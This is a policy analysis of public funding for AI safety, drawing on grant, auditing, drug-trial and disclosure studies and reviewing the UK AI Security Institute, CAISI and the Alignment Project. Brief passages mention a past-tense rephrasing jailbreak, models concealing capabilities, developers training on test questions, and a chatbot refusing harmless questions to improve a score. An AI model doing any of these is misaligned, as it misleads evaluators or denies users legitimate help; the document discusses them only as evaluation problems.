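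Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied 513 companies in the programme. He used the size of each agency's SBIR budget to separate the effect of an award from the quality of the company. Agencies have to spend the money, so a company in a field with a large budget has a better chance of winning whatever its merits. He found that a Phase 2 award of about $500,000 reduced the company's own research spending by about $530,000, so the award did not increase total research spending.

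However, only companies listed on a stock exchange had to disclose their research spending, so this estimate rests on 81 observations. Wallsten's reported statistics imply that, within the margin of error, the true displacement could be anywhere from about $80,000 to about $980,000 per award, or from a sixth of the award to nearly double it.

Wallsten's explanation for the crowding out is more persuasive than the exact figure. SBIR's rules required officials to choose proposals with good commercial prospects, which private investors also want. Officials who chose differently had more failures to explain. When the Defense Department's projects reached the market less often than other agencies' did, government auditors asked whether the department should put more emphasis on commercial success. An AI safety agency could make the same mistake if it rewarded its staff for funding methods that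 developers quickly adopted, because developers might soon have produced those methods themselves.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used better data, the department's confidential rankings of more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. It compared companies ranked just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. The officials who ranked the applicants did not know how many would win, so they couldn't easily have moved a favourite above the cutoff.

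Howell measured invention by counting patents and giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Additional citation-weighted patents per winner | About 30 | About 20 |
| The same, per $1 million of grants | About 200 | About 20 |
| Effect on number of employees | 19% more | No clear effect |
| Effect on revenue | 15% more | No clear effect |

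The Phase 2 column probably overstates the benefit of the larger award. Phase 2 had too few applicants for a cutoff comparison, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. The Phase 1 patent figure is also uncertain. It is an increase of about 250%, while the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite Howell's earlier paper on the same programme as finding an increase of at least 30%. Most companies have few patents and a handful have a great many, so the result may depend heavily on how the analyst treats extreme values.

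Howell's evidence on private money does not share this problem. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, with stronger effects for companies short of cash. If the award had only replaced private investment, that chance should not have risen. Howell concluded that the increase probably did not come from investors treating the award as a mark of quality. The money let companies build and test prototypes they could not otherwise afford.

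Wallsten and Howell disagree less than their headline results suggest. Wallsten's crowding-out estimate concerns Phase 2 awards to listed companies, which had other ways to raise money. Howell also found that Phase 2 awards achieved little, and that Phase 1 awards helped young companies most. Together, these findings suggest that public money adds most when the grant is small, the work is at an early stage and the recipient has few other backers. These conditions fit a new non-profit evaluator quite well, but not a leading AI developer.

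In both studies, some companies won awards repeatedly. In Wallsten's sample, 61 companies each received more than ten awards in three years. Howell estimated that each earlier award reduced the effect of the next by about 20%. A safety funder could limit repeat awards, but in a field with few competent evaluators, a strict limit might exclude most of the people worth funding.

Investors and founders told Howell that an application could occupy one or two employees for two months. If every applicant took that long, applicants would together spend between one and two years of working time for each Phase 1 award, most of it on proposals that failed. AI safety has a shortage of researchers, so a short form and a quick decision could help almost as much as a larger budget.

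Recipients' own results also exclude the benefits to others. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan estimated in 2022 that for every patent produced by companies with Department of Energy grants, others who learned from the research produced three more. Cohen (2026), comparing SBIR across agencies, likewise credits the energy awards with both direct results and wider benefits. Cohen also advises evaluators of the health awards to allow for how long medical products take to develop.

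### Defence research

Governments change their defence research budgets because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which usually have little to do with how promising a particular industry's research looks. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (2019; final journal version 2025), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used these changes to study how companies respond to public research money.

The researchers multiplied each national change in defence research spending by the share that each industry normally received. If aerospace normally got 40% and textiles 1%, a $1 billion increase would predict $400 million more for aerospace and $10 million more for textiles, whatever was happening in either industry. Across 26 industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, a 10% increase in public money raised companies' own research spending by about 5% the following year.

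In a separate sample of 12,586 French companies, an additional euro of public money raised company spending by about 85 cents, though the margin of error just includes zero. But neither result is close to the dollar-for-dollar displacement Wallsten found.

This crowding in may occur partly because public money pays for laboratories and training that companies can then use for their own projects. An AI developer could use publicly funded test equipment in the same way, but it might improve its models' capabilities as well as their safety. Additional private research is therefore a less reliable sign of success in AI safety than in aerospace.

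Public money for independent AI safety research would go mostly to universities, non-profits and government institutes. When Moretti and colleagues accounted for research money that went to organisations other than businesses, they found that it had no significant effect on what companies spent. They included this money only to check their main result, so the finding is weaker than the others. It gives a funder little reason to expect that university grants will either cause companies to cut their own research or attract private money that could later replace the grants.

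Moretti and colleagues also tested Goolsbee's worry about salaries. In their simpler comparisons, the number of research workers rose much more than their pay. Their estimates based on defence budgets were mostly too imprecise to confirm this.

In 2016, Panagiotis Dimos and Geoff Pugh combined the results of several dozen studies of research subsidies. They rejected the idea that public money crowds out private spending, but found no sign that it increases private spending much either. Their result is strong evidence against Kealey's claim that public money displaces more than it supplies, and a reason to treat the 85 cents as an optimistic figure.

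### Applying the grant studies to AI safety

Patents are a poor measure of AI safety research. A way to detect deception in a model would make more systems safer if a researcher published it for every developer to use than if a company patented it and charged for it, but only the patent would add to the count. Azoulay and colleagues' way of tracing influence might still be useful. They followed grants to the resulting papers and then to the patents that cited those papers. A reviewer could instead follow safety grants to papers and then to the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, though this would work only for developers that published enough detail.

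Sample size is a harder problem. Howell studied thousands of companies, and Azoulay and colleagues studied thousands of research areas, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. One of them could double or halve its safety team for reasons unconnected with any public programme, and no statistical method is likely to show whether public grants caused the change. Reviewers will therefore have to rely largely on judgement to decide whether grants crowd out developers' own safety work. They have a better chance of measuring additionality among researchers, because several hundred could apply for grants.

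Even comparing applicants requires records that agencies often keep secret. Howell could use the Department of Energy's rankings only because she became an unpaid employee. An AI safety agency could avoid this problem by recording every score and each time staff overruled one, and by asking all applicants to agree to a follow-up survey. If it waited until the first review to plan its evaluation, it would have lost touch with most of the applicants it had rejected.

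### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Public money can pay for assessments as well as research. The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain factories there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

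Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

1. The organisers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
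3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors wanted their customers to pass.

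Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (which measures how much factories typically differ). The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate information.

Many of the auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when a factory couldn't choose or pay them. Since the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors, an AI evaluator's good reputation is no substitute for sensible rules about payment and checking.

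However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may account for most of the effect. If so, paying AI evaluators from a pooled fund, as some people have proposed, would achieve less than hoped unless someone also checked the evaluators' results.

Checking assessors' work would be harder in AI than in pollution testing, where an engineer can put a second probe in the chimney and there is a right answer. Two competent evaluators can test the same AI model and get different results because one gave it better instructions, more tools or more time. A second team can rerun the same test, which would expose invented results but not a badly designed test. That team would need the same access as the original evaluator, and a developer that dislikes the first result has no reason to grant it voluntarily.

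Random assignment also works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. Few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and it would make no sense to assign that work to a cybersecurity firm at random. A regulator could still choose the evaluator, which would remove the developer's power to reward a lenient one.

The study had more influence than most. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, its clear findings on false reporting supported practical recommendations, which the researchers kept promoting inside government agencies. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. An AI safety trial would also need a government partner with the power to change who hires the evaluators.

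### Drug trials and their sponsors

Sponsors can influence a study's results without anyone fabricating data. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared drug and medical device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The evidence on reported side effects was too imprecise to show a difference.

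Poor technique did not explain the gap. By most of the usual standards, the manufacturers' studies were about as sound as the others, and they were more often properly "blinded", meaning people did not know who had received which treatment. The gap may come from decisions those standards don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak dose of a rival or choosing an outcome the drug is likely to improve. Manufacturers also prefer to pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which could innocently explain part of the gap. The review did not involve random assignment, so it can't separate these causes.

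The remedies that worked in Gujarat would only partly deal with this kind of influence. Repeating a measurement exposes a false reading, but not a funder's choice of a convenient question. An AI developer could pay for an honest and competent test of whether its chatbot insults people, and never commission a test of whether the same model conceals what it can do. To correct this, a public funder would have to decide which questions are studied as well as check the results.

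In medicine, many teams study the same drug over many years, and reviewers can eventually compare results by sponsor. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a comparable body of evidence may never build up for any one model. Reviewers might instead have to compare sponsors across many models and tests, which would make differences harder to interpret.

The Cochrane review compared manufacturers with all other sources of funding, so it does not prove that government money is neutral. A government that has bought many AI systems for its own offices may not want to learn that they are unsafe.

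### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Supporters of public information often cite restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Their findings became some of the best known in research on disclosure.

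In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness, using more hospital data and new records of diseases that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the grades. As the outbreak faded, admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with the rest of California, so the grades seemed to have reduced illness. But using the same method, the researchers found the same "effect" in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. They concluded that the original finding did not hold up.

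Their work shows that the strongest evidence for a health benefit from hygiene grades was mistaken, though not that the grades are useless. The evidence was mistaken even though hospitals recorded the harm and researchers had neighbouring counties for comparison. Evidence about published AI evaluations will usually be worse. Researchers might be able to tell whether publishing evaluations reduces common harms, such as bad medical advice, but they won't be able to tell from accident statistics whether it has prevented a catastrophe that has never happened.

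Grades can also stop being useful. In a 2012 study of several American cities, Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades did little to help customers choose. Published safety tests could have the same problem if every leading model passes them, and developers can speed this up by training their models on the questions. A public body would have to keep replacing its tests, so it would still be paying substantial amounts to produce useful information after the first few years.

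Disclosure can even hurt people. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. Officials adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things about a patient that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their published scores by operating on healthier people.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues studied the effects of the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania. They used national records of elderly heart attack patients to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. After the report cards were published, surgeons in the two states shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, which was one of the policy's aims. Overall, though, treatment cost more and sicker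 patients did worse. The data ended in 1994, so the report cards might have become more useful later, as officials improved the adjustments.

An AI developer could respond to a published score in much the same way. If evaluators counted only harmful answers about suicide, the developer could make its chatbot refuse every question on the subject, even harmless factual ones. Its score would improve, but people looking for help would get less of it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also counting unnecessary refusals, if they can agree on which ones those are.

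Dranove and colleagues detected the damage only because they followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had an operation. Death rates among surgical patients alone would have made the policy look better than it was. A similar study of AI would need records of the people a system refused to help and of what happened to them afterwards. Developers hold the records of refusals, but for the most part nobody knows what those people did next.

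## How publicly funded AI safety bodies have performed

AI safety has only a few public bodies, and the best known are about three years old, whereas economists who study grants and auditors in other fields can compare hundreds of recipients. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced AI models. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They do similar work but have very different budgets and standing within their governments.

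### Budgets

The 2025 spending review gave the British institute £240 million over four years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and a budget table from DSIT (2025) gives it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Its annual budget was therefore cut by 9% and then frozen. If inflation is 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

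The outlook improved in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million on 24 October, and the Budget confirmed it four days later. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) and *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, both list the sum among the Budget's measures. But HM Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If it were all spent in one year, it would triple that year's budget but leave no additional money for the next, which would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

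CAISI has much less money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount was a maximum, since the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ guaranteed CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "no less than" $55 million for AI research but allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its current funding to about $15 million a year. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

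For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI, some of which would fund a new grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. CAISI would therefore have less for testing models than it has now once the loan runs out. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its version on 12 November.

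Neither version had become law by mid-November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies close to the previous year's spending, which for CAISI would mean $10 million.

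Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. At a House hearing that FedScoop covered, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more money. He pointed to recruitment, because people who can test advanced models earn far more at the companies that build them. A budget that Congress settles every year, often months late, makes recruitment harder.

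The House bill would cut the National Science Foundation, which pays outside researchers in every field, by $1.5 billion, according to AERA. That is a hundred times what the bill offers CAISI, the in-house institute. Nobody knows how much of the cut would fall on AI safety, but someone who counted only CAISI's budget could conclude that public support rose in a year when it fell.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
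|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT, a ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Basic annual budget | £60 million | Up to $10 million |
| Additional money | £120 million, period not stated | $10 million loan over two years |
| Funding already planned | To 2029/30 | None beyond the stopgap law |
| Power to demand access to a model | None | None |

### What the testing has found

Both institutes depend on developers to give them access to models. The British institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which shows that voluntary access can work. But because access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw it from an evaluator it dislikes.

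Transformer compared the two institutes using system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found.

This is some evidence that the larger budget buys more, but developers write the system cards and choose whom to credit. CAISI may also report flaws privately, particularly those that concern national security. It has found serious security flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering two in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and said it had fixed them within one business day.

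It is harder to tell what either institute has added. If a developer would have found the same flaw a week later, public testing saved the developer a week and some money. The developer may also have searched less thoroughly because it expected free help. techUK had asked the government to give the British institute more money, and called the increase a "welcome win". The industry may want a credible tester because customers trust it, and may also prefer that someone else pay for the testing.

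An institute could measure its contribution fairly cheaply. Before the institute shared its findings, the developer would give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it had found on its own. If the developer had listed 20 flaws and the institute had found 10, including 6 on the developer's list, the institute would have added 4.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The institute found 6 of the developer's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 10 flaws are 30% of the total, so the total is about 33. The two teams found 24 different flaws, so both missed about nine. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The true number of missed flaws is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers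 the estimate.

### Influence on government decisions

Good test results are of little use to the public if nobody acts on them. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision nevertheless came from a contest among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. CAISI also had little part in the decisions to delay and later approve GPT-5.6.

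The British institute has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its staff can bring findings to someone with veto power, though these connections give the institute no veto of its own.

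Those connections also have drawbacks. A tester who advises the prime minister has a reason to avoid embarrassing him in public, and people from intelligence agencies are used to keeping findings secret. A public body with weaker ties to ministers might be more independent but have less effect.

### The publication dispute at CAISI

Three events in the spring of 2026 suggest that the US administration was willing to interfere with its own testers. Transformer describes all three:

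- In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials had chosen to lead CAISI, four days after he started. The article attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.
- In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a part of its website describing CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.
- In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

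Anyone with an archived copy of the website can check the second event. The ban on publishing is harder to check, because outsiders can't easily tell a suppressed report from an unfinished one. Transformer has an interest in the subject, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a good deal of AI safety research. Transformer discloses this. The account is specific enough to take seriously but less certain than the budget figures, so it would be wise to look for an official document or a second reporter's account before relying heavily on it.

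If the report is right, CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the government, which funds it and decides who may read its test results. The testing could still make models safer, because developers learn about the flaws it finds. But the public learns nothing from assessments that stay inside the Commerce Department, so they can't help a hospital choose a chatbot.

Selective publication might be worse than publishing nothing. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American models it tested. The finding may well be accurate, but it also suited a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI. If officials released unflattering reports only about foreign models,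 every report could be correct and readers would still get a false picture of which models were dangerous. The Cochrane review of drug trials similarly found that manufacturers' studies were technically sound but still favoured the manufacturers.

More funding would not have prevented any of this. An administration that can remove the head of a $15 million institute can also remove the head of a $100 million one, and a larger institute would probably attract more of its attention. A legal duty to publish within a fixed time, with a narrow exception for details that would help attackers, would help more. Officials could still abuse the exception, but they would have to give a reason for using it.

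### Limits of the British institute

The British institute looks much healthier, but it has little formal protection either. As a directorate of a ministry, it has no board of its own and no statute that sets out its duties. A minister could stop it publishing without asking Parliament. It has fared better than CAISI apparently because of the attitudes of recent governments, which could change at an election.

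Ministers have already changed the remit of the UK's AI Safety Institute once. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the gravest dangers, but the change shows that ministers decide which questions the institute studies. A researcher there who thought biased systems were an important danger would have had to study them elsewhere.

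Its funding is less secure than a four-year table suggests, because DSIT calls the figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that is not delivering what it expected. This is a kind of sunset by review, but DSIT both sets the criteria and judges whether they have been met. The arrangement would be easy to defend if DSIT said in advance what it expected. Otherwise, DSIT could use it to quietly punish an awkward finding.

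The government also wants AI companies to succeed in Britain. The package that gave the institute £120 million put another £60 million into a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. If the institute found a serious fault in a model from one of those companies, the government would own part of the company and employ the people deciding whether to publish the fault.

### The Alignment Project

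Both governments could avoid some of these problems by paying outside researchers. The British institute does this through several funds. One is a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, which offers grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The largest is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

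The project began in the summer of 2025 with about £15 million. By 20 February 2026 it had over £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant can't have been much more than £450,000, and was probably less, because DSIT was planning a second round for summer 2026. Grant-holders can also get computing time, and advice from the institute's scientists.

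The money comes from a mixture of public, philanthropic and commercial sources:

| Type of backer | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI developers and cloud companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
| Charities and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| British public agencies | UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
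| Bodies in other countries | Australia's AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |

The last row is some encouraging evidence that countries will not just leave safety research to each other, because Australia and Canada contributed when they could have waited to read the results for free. The announcement does not include the amounts, however, and a small contribution made to gain a place in the coalition would be weaker evidence than a large one.

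#### Whether company money threatens independence

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The arrangement does fairly well on the three questions about independence (who pays, who chooses the question and who may publish). The institute runs the fund and selects the projects. A professor with a grant has no contract with OpenAI and doesn't know which pounds came from the company. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when their fees came from a central pool, which is a reason to prefer this arrangement to direct grants from a developer.

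However, factories had to pay for an audit every year, whatever the auditor found, whereas OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is voluntary. Even without being asked, staff who hope for a second £5.6 million from OpenAI might hesitate to fund a proposal to show that the company's main safety technique does not work. This pressure would mostly disappear if developers promised their money for five years and gave up any right to withdraw it.

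Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to AI developers. Its advisory board includes Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Finding experts without such ties would be hard in a field this small, and a standard rule that advisers leave the room when a proposal concerns their employer would deal with the worst conflicts of interest.

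The choice of subject may be a larger risk. Alignment research helps developers because a model that does what people intend is a better product. They would have less reason to fund research on, say, how often companies break their own safety commitments. If the institute expanded the subjects that attract company money and neglected the rest, developers would be steering its research even if they took no part in grant decisions.

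The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will depend much more heavily on companies. HM Treasury is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and each company's credits can only be spent with that company. After a few years, the lab might find it expensive to stop using the two developers' models, even if it had doubts about them. That dependence would matter more for a lab that evaluates AI than for one that watches for diseases, so the arrangement is a poor one for the institute to copy.

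#### Whether public money attracted private money

Supporters could cite the same £5.6 million as proof that public funding attracts private money. Whether it did so here depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the £5.6 million.

OpenAI might otherwise have spent the money on its own safety team, in which case the total amount of safety research would be unchanged, but more of it would be independent. Or it might have given the money directly to outside researchers, as it did in 2023, when it announced $10 million of grants for alignment research. In that case the main change is that a public body now chooses the recipients. The fund increased the total only if OpenAI would have spent the money on something else, such as training a larger model. Mia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research, said that the contribution complements its internal work. If so, the first possibility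 is less likely, but a donor could be expected to say this.

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings in, on average, £2 of private research spending in the long run. The Alignment Project has so far brought in much less. Even if all of the £12 million it gained after its launch was new private money, that would be 80 pence for each pound of the original £15 million, some of which was also private. The comparison is a little unfair, because the £2 includes research that companies do for themselves years later. DSIT's average also covers everything from drugs to aircraft, so it is no evidence about AI safety.

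The first grants date from February 2026, so an evaluation could not yet reveal much about additionality. With only 60 grants, even a cutoff comparison would be imprecise. Suppose the institute compared the 15 weakest winners with the 15 strongest losers, and that the number of papers people publish typically varies by about two. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly one and a half papers, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. The institute could learn more by combining results from several rounds, especially if it awarded some grants at random, as Wallsten suggested.

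Whatever a fund like this one adds in total, its research is harder for a government to suppress. As CAISI's experience shows, an administration can tell its own employees not to publish. It would have a much harder time silencing 60 research teams in eight countries, most of which do not work for it. It could refuse to renew their grants, but by then they would have published their results.

### Public reports and databases

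Some public money pays for information, most prominently the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers have full discretion over the text, which is unusual. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approving the text makes it harder for delegates to disown, and also lets them insist on weaker wording. The AI report has less of that official backing, but its writers could say what they thought the evidence showed.

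The report has weaknesses that editorial freedom can't fix. It summarises other people's research, so a ban on publishing at CAISI leaves it with less to summarise. Much of the field's public work also relies on the same few people. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This isn't improper, but it means the report is not a fully separate check on the quality of the project's research.

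A database of AI flaws would be more useful day to day. The United States already has a public one for ordinary software, NIST's National Vulnerability Database. When somebody finds a flaw, it gets an identification number, and NIST staff add a description and a severity score. Security teams use the entries to decide what to fix first. In 2024, House members from both parties introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have had NIST extend the database to AI systems.

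The extension would be harder than it sounds. A software flaw usually belongs to a specific version of a program, and a patch removes it. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get past the safeguards on models from several developers, though it may work only some of the time, and no patch removes the problem. NIST would have to decide how often an attack must succeed to count as a flaw, and whether one trick that works on five models is one entry or five. It would also have to hold back details until developers had responded, as software researchers do, without letting developers delay publication indefinitely.

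The software database also shows the risk of relying on uncertain funding. In early 2024 NIST fell far behind in analysing new entries, and thousands of known flaws went without a severity rating. In April 2025 the federal contract for the numbering system on which the database relies came within a day of expiring before officials extended it, and users had no substitute ready. The House Appropriations Committee's report for fiscal 2027 does support staff to run the database and analyse entries.

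Incidents need to be investigated as well as listed. According to Professional Security, the October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to cases in which AI agents go rogue. The unit could provide information that developers withhold about their own accidents if it publishes what it learns, as air accident investigators do. If it keeps its findings secret, like an intelligence agency, it will protect the government's systems but teach others very little.

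### Prizes, and schemes in Canada and the European Union

The proposed Reliable AI Research Act in the United States includes prize competitions. An advantage of prizes is that the government pays only for success. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a prize competition in a related field. Teams in its AI Cyber Challenge built AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The winners received $4 million in August 2025, and the finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use.

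That contest worked partly because the organisers had planted flaws in the software and could count how many each team found. Few safety problems can be tested this way. Nobody can yet plant a hidden motive in a model and be confident that it resembles the ones that might arise naturally, so a prize for detecting hidden motives could go to a method that works only on planted ones. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work unpaid for a year or two, which in AI are mostly the teams that least need public money.

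Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which it launched in November 2024. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research runs part of the research programme at arm's length from the government, and also backs the British Alignment Project. At C$10 million a year, the Canadian institute is smaller than CAISI, but it has a five-year budget, which CAISI has never had.

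The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to give access to their models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in evaluating dangerous capabilities. Testers with these legal powers don't have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. But because the Commission enforces the law, developers have more reason to be guarded with it than with the British institute. The Commission also has no general duty to publish what its experts find.

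## Public programmes that were expected to become self-supporting

None of the AI safety bodies has had to manage without public money yet, so this section uses six older American programmes to show what can happen when it stops. The government meant its support to be temporary in four of them. The other two apparently had no plan to become self-supporting, but the library of medical guidelines lost its federal money and the catalogue of software flaws nearly did.

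### A six-year limit that Congress removed

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), a network of centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers, had the clearest funding cutoff of the six programmes. Under the 1988 law that created it, the federal government would pay half of a centre's costs for three years and a shrinking share for three more, and could not pay anything after the sixth year.

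Congress expected royalties to replace federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership's centres, with manufacturers paying to license advanced technology that the centres passed on from federal laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (2021) explains why this failed. In 1991, two years after the first centres opened, Congress's auditors found that small manufacturers mostly needed proven technology, and that the laboratories' inventions were too expensive, untested and complex for them. The centres began offering more ordinary help, such as advice on financial systems and staff training. Manufacturers paid fees for this help, but the centres still depended on federal and state money.

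As the first centres reached the six-year limit, Congress granted them extensions. The American Institute of Physics reported in 1997 that hearings had raised concern that six years was too short. Congress abolished the limit in 1998. According to NIST, which runs the programme, a centre could then receive a third of its funding from the federal government if it passed an independent review. Since 2017 the government has been able to pay up to half of a centre's funding for as long as the centre operates.

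A study that NIST sponsored in 1998 argued that self-support would exclude the small manufacturers the programme was meant to serve. To replace the public money, centres would have to take on bigger projects, charge more and rely on repeat customers, and many small manufacturers couldn't afford that. NIST had an interest in this conclusion, but the size of the subsidy makes it plausible. In fiscal 2020 Congress provided $146 million and the centres dealt with 9,741 manufacturers, or about $15,000 for each.

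The programme's own claims of success are hard to reconcile with this. In a survey covering fiscal 2019, clients credited the centres with $1.5 billion in savings, while Congress had provided $140 million. If the savings were real, clients could have replaced the federal money with less than a tenth of them. Perhaps clients exaggerated, which would be a reason to doubt the advice's value, or a few of them made most of the savings. They may also have been unable to tell beforehand whether the advice would be worth its price, a problem Arrow identified with selling information. That would be a reason to subsidise the advice.

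Fee income also depends on the economy. The centres' income from client fees fell by 13.4% between fiscal 2008 and 2009, during a recession, so a centre that could support itself in 2007 might not have been able to two years later.

Abolishing the limit didn't make the funding secure. George W. Bush cited the original law when he proposed ending federal support, and Donald Trump proposed the same in every budget of his first term, but Congress kept paying. Senator Schiff's office says in its summary of the *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), which supports the programme, that the Commerce Secretary suspended funding for centres in ten states in April 2025. That October, NIST wrote that it would end the programme because it did not fit the secretary's priorities, according to IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*.

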